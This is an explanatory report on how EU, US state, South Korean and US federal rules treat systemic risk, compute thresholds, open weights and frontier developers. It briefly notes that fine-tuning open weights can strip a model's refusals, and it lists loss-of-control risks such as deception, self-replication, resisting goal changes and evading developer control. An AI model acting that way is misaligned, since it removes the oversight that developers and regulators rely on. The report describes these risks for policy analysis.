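# How AI Regulation Treats Systemic Risk and the Proliferation of Powerful Models

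## Models, weights, compute and the laws in outline

AI law began mostly with rules about how organizations such as employers, banks and police forces may use the software. Since 2023, the European Union, South Korea, the US government and two US states have added rules about the underlying models. General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many different products, and these rules put the most capable ones in a top tier whose developers have heavier duties than everyone else. The tier responds to two worries, systemic risk and proliferation. Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products that other firms build on them. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability, such as expert hacking, to more people, groups and states.

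A government's options for dealing with systemic risk or proliferation depend on how developers make powerful models and on what a copy of a model consists of.

### Training, weights and the cost of a copy

A large language model, the kind of model these laws are mostly aimed at, is a very long calculation. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the US Congress's audit office, defines weights as numerical parameters that make the results of certain operations count more or less heavily.

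Training sets the weights. They start random, so the model at first produces gibberish. The developer's computers then run a stretch of text through the model and compare its prediction at each point with the token that came next. For every weight, they work out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and they adjust it slightly in that direction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so even the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

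A second stage, post-training, uses worked examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone who steals the weights has no separate safeguard to break. A developer can, however, add filters around a model that it runs itself.

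Regulators often measure the size of a training effort in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of two numbers. For a model in which every weight takes part in every prediction, a good estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation per second without stopping, they would need about 150 million years to do that many. FLOP here means a total number of operations and is easily confused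 with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

Meta says training that model took about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to about 60 million dollars, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. The resulting file of weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive and can be sent over an ordinary one-gigabit line in under two hours. Unlike enriched uranium, where a second bomb's worth takes about as much work to produce as the first, a model's weights can be copied with almost no work, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

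Running the copy still takes substantial hardware. Its 810 gigabytes exceed the combined memory of eight H100 chips, so running the model at full precision takes more than eight of them, and serving a million users takes a data centre. This is one reason why governments that worry about who has powerful models also regulate chips.

### Fine-tuning, distillation, hosted access and open weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training because the model already handles language and only needs adjusting. Low-rank adaptation, a popular shortcut, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, often numbering less than one per cent of the originals. Someone who holds the weights can also train a model to stop refusing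 requests by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance with them.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which outsiders can rarely see. The version now common for language models needs only text. The developer fine-tunes the student on the teacher's written answers, often including the reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained this way on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. The student picks up the abilities that the examples cover, usually in a weaker form. Because no weights are transferred, a rule that controls the transfer of weights does not apply to distillation.

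With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers use the model over the internet, through a chat app or an interface for other software. They receive the model's answers but never its weights. Every request passes through the developer's system, so the developer can screen it, keep a record, cut off a customer, or replace the model at short notice. Much of what people loosely call "AI safeguards" works only under this arrangement.

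An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Researchers can take it apart, a hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patient records anywhere, and no supplier can raise the price or cut off the service. The developer, for its part, cannot take the model back. If someone finds a dangerous ability a year later, it is in every copy. (Open weights are less than open source in the full sense, which would include the training code and enough about the data for others to rebuild the model. Many developers publish the weights and keep the data to themselves.)

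### From rules on uses to rules on models

The older approach remains in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk based on what they are used for. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of face images. Scoring exams, sorting CVs and judging credit applications are high-risk uses. The same software could face almost no rules if it were used to rank recipes.

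The Commission drafted that scheme in April 2021, when a typical AI product did one thing. General-purpose models fit it badly. One model can sort CVs, tutor a child and write malicious code. A company that builds a CV sorter on such a model cannot inspect how the model was trained and can do little to fix a flaw in it, and every other company that builds on the model inherits the same flaw. Some of the misuse that most worries governments involves no regulated product, such as when a person asks a chatbot for help breaking into a network. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU's legislators added separate rules for the models themselves.

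The other reason was cost. Few firms can pay for the largest training runs, and a regulator can supervise a handful of developers more easily than millions of users. Legislators have openly relied on this. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, New York now follows California in defining a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

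A fair objection to regulating models is that they harm people only through their use, and a rule on the model cannot tell a good use from a bad one. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), faces this problem. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, because the skills used to break into a system can also be used to find vulnerabilities that need patching.

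The argument from cost also has a gap. It applies to training a leading model from scratch, but not to fine-tuning a downloaded model or distilling a hosted one, which far more people can afford. Rules on developers are therefore most effective before a model's release and less effective afterwards, especially if the weights are open. This is a reason to keep rules on uses as well, as the EU did.

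### The main instruments

Eight instruments make up most of the law, and near-law, on the top tier.

| Instrument | Date | What it does about models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed 30 October 2023 | Made developers of very large models report training and safety tests to the government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | In force 1 August 2024 | Sets duties for general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk | In force; model duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
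| US AI Diffusion Rule | Published 15 January 2025 | Required export licences for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models | Unenforced since May 2025; reportedly repealed November 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Promulgated 21 January 2025 | Requires risk management for AI systems above a set amount of training compute | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and frontier developers to report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
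| New York RAISE Act | First signed December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | Sets duties close to California's and creates a new state office with power to make rules | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Sets up voluntary government review of models with advanced hacking ability | In force; companies agreed a framework in August 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |

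Only the EU, South Korean and California laws bind developers today, with New York's to follow in January. At the federal level, the United States has export controls on chips and voluntary arrangements, but no law in force that places general safety duties on developers of frontier models.

Executive orders are easy to reverse. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. Three days after that, he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which directed agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and suspend or undo any that conflicted with the new policy. Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations survives in state law. California adopted it, and MultiState's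 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York did too, after dropping an additional test based on training cost.

The AI Diffusion Rule has the most complicated history of the eight. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule was unusual in treating weights themselves as an export, though only those of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to its Federal Register abstract. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it, and many accounts give this as the date the rule was rescinded.

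The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, because Commerce had not completed the rulemaking needed to remove it. Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested the ruling in November 2025. Commerce had published two versions of its announcement, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. GAO also concluded that Commerce's blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

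The Commerce Department probably repealed the AI Diffusion Rule formally in November 2026, after leaving it unenforced for eighteen months. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports the repeal and an exemption for US-headquartered firms in five countries. It is an investor newsletter, which is a weak source for a point of law, but the exemption matches the export rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule, which took effect on 19 November, extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, exempts qualifying US-headquartered buyers there, and restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries. The official press release (BIS, 2026) covers remote access to chips and does not mention the repeal.

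New York's act also went through two versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 version and replaces it with a new article, so older summaries are unreliable. Both state laws face some federal pressure. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order published in the Federal Register, directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot undo a state statute by itself, which would take a court, Congress or the state.

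Order 14409 expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence for new models. It left the details of review to a framework that the government would design with the industry. The leading companies agreed a framework with officials at the White House on 4 August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that week that the government was not publishing the text. Outsiders therefore know the order's outline but not the terms on which the companies take part.

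The accord of September 2026 is public and short. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explain that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is the president's preferred name for AI. Each company agrees to keep strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On the day of the signing, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, found its enforcement unclear. The text leaves room for making the steps law later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, pointed out that the companies were already taking some of those steps or had promised to.

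## What counts as a general-purpose or frontier model

A law can attach its duties to a model, to a system built on the model, or to the company behind them. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes a system once someone adds components such as a user interface. A bank's customer-service chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it may also be used in many other products. The company that trained the model has staff, security practices and trade secrets that are part of neither the model nor the system. Lawmakers in the EU, California and South Korea have chosen differently among these three, and each definition leaves out some dangerous models.

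### The EU definition

Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, defines a general-purpose model through these elements:

- Training on "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision the material supplies its own answers, as in next-token prediction. The words "including where" come before this element, so it describes the usual case and is not a condition.
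- "Significant generality", and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. This is the core of the definition.
- Any route to market. A download, hosted access and a physical copy all count.
- Suitability for building into "a variety of downstream systems or applications".
- An exception for models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The legislators set no numerical threshold for "significant" or "wide". They did not add one in July 2026 either, when an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. None of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the definition.

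The number comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As an "indicative criterion", the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), or turn text into images or video. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law bindingly, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines. At the two-dollar chip rental price used above for Llama 3.1, 10²³ FLOP costs about $160,000, so a small company can afford to train a model above the threshold. The EU's top tier starts a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

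The Commission derived the figure from a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) that mentions models with at least a billion parameters, roughly the same as weights. It estimated that training eight models of about that size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold matches the billion-parameter mark only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million but exceeds it, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as the first.

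The second half of the criterion, the modality test, is based on the idea that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range than any other kind of output. A chess or weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP therefore fails the test. A model that only transcribes speech, trained with the same compute, meets both halves of the criterion, but the Commission still doesn't consider it general-purpose because its only task is narrow. Conversely, an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

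### Providers and modifiers

The duties for general-purpose models apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for money or free. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. A developer that uploads a model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. The European Commission explains in its answers to companies that an employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider. The duties apply wherever the provider is based. A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider.

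Developers keep changing their models after release. The European Commission treats everything a provider makes from one large pre-training run (the main run that builds a model's general abilities) as a single model, even if later versions have different names. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission accepts that a version released now may still benefit from that delay if it comes from an older run.

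Other companies' changes follow a different rule. A downstream modifier, such as a firm that fine-tunes a model it did not train, becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is

compute used for the modification > one third of the original training compute.

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training, which would cost about $13 million at the same rental price, stays below it.

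If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for any other general-purpose model. The company in the example would then be a provider, even with the same model and the same amount of compute, because the original developer kept its figure secret.

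A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model was in the top tier, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the modifier takes on the top tier's duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson explained that many European firms adapt existing models instead of developing their own, and that small changes should not burden them unduly.

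### California and South Korea

California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and anyone who has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also meets the $500 million revenue threshold, based on its revenue and that of its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

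South Korea's AI Basic Act places its safety duties on "AI business operators" for "AI systems" whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. These operators include both developers and companies that offer services built on another firm's model.

| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the top tier attaches to | The model | The company, by way of its models | The system |
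| Test of generality | Yes | Yes | None in the statute |
| Training compute | 10²³ FLOP to count as general-purpose, 10²⁵ for the top tier | 10²⁶ operations | Set by decree |
| Size of company | Irrelevant | Revenue above $500 million | Irrelevant |

### The case for regulating the company

Two months before California passed SB 53, a policy analyst and a law professor argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that the company should be the trigger for frontier regulation, because the model is the wrong thing to measure. The state's revenue test moves part of the way towards this idea.

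Training compute is a weak proxy for how dangerous a model is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve when they get more computing time per question, which training compute does not measure.

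They add that training compute is becoming harder to define. A statute has to settle whether to count compute used to produce artificial training data, compute spent on a failed run that the developer restarted, and compute used for learning after release. If one model designs a more efficient successor, someone has to decide whether the successor inherits the first model's legal status. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could design their training to stay just under the compute threshold.

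Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for lawmakers to drop the proxy and name the dangerous abilities directly, since researchers still disagree about how to measure many of them. Doing so would also give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would subject them to regulation.

Another premise of the argument is that some risks don't come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together may be riskier than either alone.

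Finally, they argue that companies are easier to keep track of than models. By their count, five to ten US firms work at the frontier, and the list changes more slowly than the technology. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. A regulator could require these firms to report new dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, without anyone having to decide what counts as a "new" model. US law similarly regulates banks as companies, but it regulates medicines product by product because a drug doesn't suddenly become riskier when its maker's internal procedures fail.

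The premise about risks outside any one model seems the strongest, because better ways of measuring models wouldn't rebut it. But the proposal still has to define the models it has in mind. Its sample clause requires the billion dollars to be spent on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", which brings back the EU's question about generality. The choice of financial measure also greatly affects which companies are covered. A start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on training and has no revenue would fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, but it would not be a "large" developer in California.

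Companies might split themselves up to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that with so few firms the attempt would be obvious. Small developers that make or release a dangerous model are a much harder problem for them. If models well behind the frontier can help someone build a biological weapon, a rule for billion-dollar companies misses most of the developers who matter. They concede that they have no very good answer, but suggest separate rules for such developers while there are still few of them, and heavy investment in defences. They also argue that the largest companies would need their own rules even then. That seems right, but it makes company-based regulation a supplement to rules on models, at least for a government that is mainly worried about proliferation.

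### A biology model, a fine-tune and an agent

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a US research non-profit, released Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 times the EU criterion. Evo 2 can write new DNA sequences, and its developers kept viruses that infect humans and animals out of the training data as a precaution. It still probably falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because DNA is a string of letters but not language in the sense that led the Commission to choose language generation as a test. One could argue that predicting the effects of mutations and writing genomes are distinct tasks, though they lie within a single field. California's requirement of a broad data set would exclude a model like this at any size. The lawmakers' focus on generality makes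 sense for harms that spread through many products, but much less for a specialist tool with one dangerous use. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The one-third rule has a different weakness when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100,000 examples of a thousand tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of that, and could be enough to remove the model's refusals. The rule assumes that a model changes roughly in proportion to the compute spent on it, which is false for safeguards. The Commission could still treat the person who removed the refusals as a provider, because compute is only its indicator and the underlying test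 includes a significant change in systemic risk. But it would have to find that person, who may have posted the weights under a pseudonym.

Compute thresholds are hard to apply to an agent assembled from several models, because compute is counted separately for each model. Suppose a company links twenty models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they used 10²⁶, but each is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission adds the figures up when a developer merges several sets of weights into one network, but these models stay separate and only exchange messages. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's abilities depend as much on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory, as on the model itself. The European Commission classes a typical agent as a system with at least one general-purpose model inside, so the assembler faces the Act's rules on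 systems. Autonomy and tool use can also count towards placing an underlying model in the top tier, but nothing in this scheme measures the assembled agent as a whole against that tier. A rule that applied to companies instead of models would handle this case better only if the assembler were large.

### Models kept for internal use

The AI Act has a gap for models that a company never sells but uses heavily itself, for example to write code or design the next model. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 covers anyone who places a system on the market or puts it "into service", and putting a system into service includes a developer's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

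The Commission has narrowed the gap by interpreting internal use as placing a model on the market, at least when the use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A model that a laboratory uses to sort European job applicants would qualify, but it is much less clear that one used only for research on its successor would. Developers also can't avoid the rules by selling a product and withholding the model inside it. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites a recital under which that model also counts as placed on the market, and criticizes the Commission for not explaining the limits of this.

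Legal scholars have begun to argue for wider coverage. Ansari cites Matteo Pistillo's conclusion that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. The wording of Article 2 supports this conclusion for systems, but the argument is harder to make for a model on its own.

On the Commission's reading, whether EU duties cover an unreleased model that is stronger than anything its developer sells depends on which pre-training run it came from. If the developer made it by further training from the same run as a model already on sale in the EU, the two are legally one model and the duties cover both. If it came from a new run, the developer can argue that it is not yet a provider of that model, especially if it has no plans to release it.

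California's SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition depends on training a model rather than releasing it. The law also requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

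## What the law means by systemic risk

The reports California collects on internal use concern "catastrophic risk", which the state defines by the number of casualties and the dollar amount of damage. The EU's top tier depends on "systemic risk", a broader concept defined without such numbers. The term comes from banking, and EU legislators had already changed its meaning in their law on online platforms before they used it for AI.

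### From banks to online platforms

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down, not just one firm in it. Suppose bank A owes bank B €10 billion, and B has €8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If A collapses and repays nothing, B fails too, exposing its own creditors to losses. Banks that owe each other nothing can also fail together if they all hold the same kind of asset and its price falls. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes a definition by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott that covers both cases: "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They count it as evidence of such a breakdown when most or all of the parts move together.

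The term means something different in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. The DSA's systemic-risk duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Carey notes, the DSA doesn't define systemic risk. It lists four groups of harm that these companies must assess: the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and to people's health and well-being. These risks are systemic because so many people use the service, and one platform's failure need not bring down another.

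The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" is further from the term's meaning in banking. Carey points out that a financial crisis starts inside the financial system, whereas many of the harms expected from AI models come from their effects on society.

### The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

EU digital laws use risk to determine both which companies they cover and what those companies must do, as Palumbo (2026) explains in an article on the DSA and the AI Act. In the AI Act, systemic risk determines which models belong in the top tier, and providers of those models must assess and reduce it. Article 3(65) defines the term in a single sentence, which appears with the related definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

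The law defines "risk" separately, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An unlikely event can therefore count if the harm would be severe enough.

Next, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition depends on how a model compares with others, not on how dangerous it is. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test of hacking ability in January, when the best models score 72, and by December the best score 95. The model is still as useful to a criminal, but it no longer matches the most advanced ones. If every model were harmless, the best would still have high-impact capabilities. The article also doesn't specify how close to the top a model must be, or whether matching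 the leaders in one field, such as virology, is enough.

A moving standard is reasonable to the extent that new dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models, and that once an ability is common, controlling one more model that has it prevents little. This argument is weaker when the ability is common only in the sense that ten companies offer it behind good safeguards, because an eleventh model that is slightly less capable but poorly safeguarded could add a lot of risk.

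The third clause requires "a significant impact on the Union market", because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonize the rules of its internal market. The impact can come from the models' "reach", or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of victims. Recital 110 comes closest to giving a scale, mentioning chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity.

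Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to their customers. A hidden flaw in a model that 5,000 products share is the clearest example and the closest the Act comes to the banking sense of systemic risk. A terrorist using a chatbot to help develop a pathogen fits less well, because the pathogen doesn't spread through software suppliers.

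### Ability or reach

The definition can be read to mean either that systemic risk comes from what a model can do or that it comes from how many people and firms depend on the model. The choice between these readings matters a great deal for weak models with many users and strong models with few, but it hardly matters for the best-known chatbots, which are both powerful and popular.

Article 3(65) gives more weight to a model's capabilities than to its reach. A risk is systemic only if it involves high-impact capabilities, while reach is only one way for a risk to affect the market. The recitals are less consistent. Recital 110 says that systemic risks grow with both capabilities and reach. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111* page says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but adds in the same sentence that a model should also count as presenting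 systemic risks if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 political agreement, had already listed the match between systemic risk and highly capable models among the difficulties ahead.

A model can also enter the top tier because of how many users it has. Article 51, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists seven criteria, and five of them describe the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results. The other two are based on the number of users. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Annex, the Commission must presume a high impact once a model is available to at least 10,000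 registered business users in the EU. The Annex sets no threshold for end-users, although Carey gives a figure of one million.

If a model were designated for its reach alone, its provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks. But Article 3(65) limits these to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model wouldn't have. Read literally, the Act would put the model in the top tier but leave its provider no systemic risks to assess. A court could avoid this by giving full weight to the words "an impact equivalent" in Article 51, since they would otherwise have very little effect.

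The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, most clearly gives more weight to a model's capabilities than to its reach. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists a link to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, and growth with the model's reach as only a "contributing" one. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties related to systemic risk, because the legal definition centres on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for such risks.

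Their reading of Article 3(65) is the more natural one, though it leaves society's dependence on a popular but unremarkable model to other laws.

### The Code's four risks and its method for finding others

Companies that sign the safety chapter assess four specified risks for every top-tier model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes the resulting harm much greater. Accidents count as well as attacks.
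- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

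Signatories have to look for other systemic risks too. They first list candidates under five headings taken from Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, the concentration of power, and harm to public mental health and non-human welfare. Signatories must also consider past incidents, what they learn from monitoring their models after release, and any information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

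Companies then analyse each candidate risk. The three essential characteristics repeat the legal definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the possibility of spread along the value chain. There are also six contributing characteristics: the risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, develop faster than anyone can respond, set off further risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate damage. The Code also lists 37 possible sources of risk, of which 14 are capabilities, 10 are tendencies such as discriminatory bias, and 13 are circumstances such as the number of users or how the company releases the model.

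The company uses this analysis to decide which candidate risks are systemic, and it writes scenarios for how each could happen. The Code has no formula for weighing the characteristics against each other.

Emotional dependence on chatbots shows how much this leaves to providers' judgement. The risk falls under public mental health, grows with the number of users, and may be hard to reverse. But models well behind the frontier can also keep lonely people talking for hours, so one provider could conclude in good faith that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. Another could keep it, arguing that better memory and persuasion make the newest models much more dangerous in this respect.

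### Catastrophic risk in the US states

California's definition is narrower and more concrete. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either

- more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or
- property damage or losses of more than $1 billion.

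The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

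The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York the same numbers, three kinds of conduct and exclusions as California. The original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced this with California's definition. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also had a higher threshold, of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

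Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models when its governor signed one on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

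These laws are less precise than their numbers make them look, because they set how severe the harm must be but not how likely. A developer still has to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths is "material". The harm must also come from a single incident, so one autonomous fraud that takes $1.1 billion is large enough, but ten unconnected frauds of $200 million each are not, even though they total $2 billion.

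The condition about human oversight leaves a larger gap. If a criminal directs a frontier model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight, and as long as the model obeys, the attack fits none of the three kinds of conduct. The same attack would fit if the model ran it alone. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence covers both cases because it includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

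The states are stricter than the EU about abilities that have already spread. Their definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". So if a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, its developer can't excuse it by pointing to an open-weight model that does the same. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the standard moves as models improve, so a model's abilities can stop counting as high-impact once better models exist.

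### Three hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly when a model is powerful without being popular, or popular without being powerful, and when the harm is gradual.

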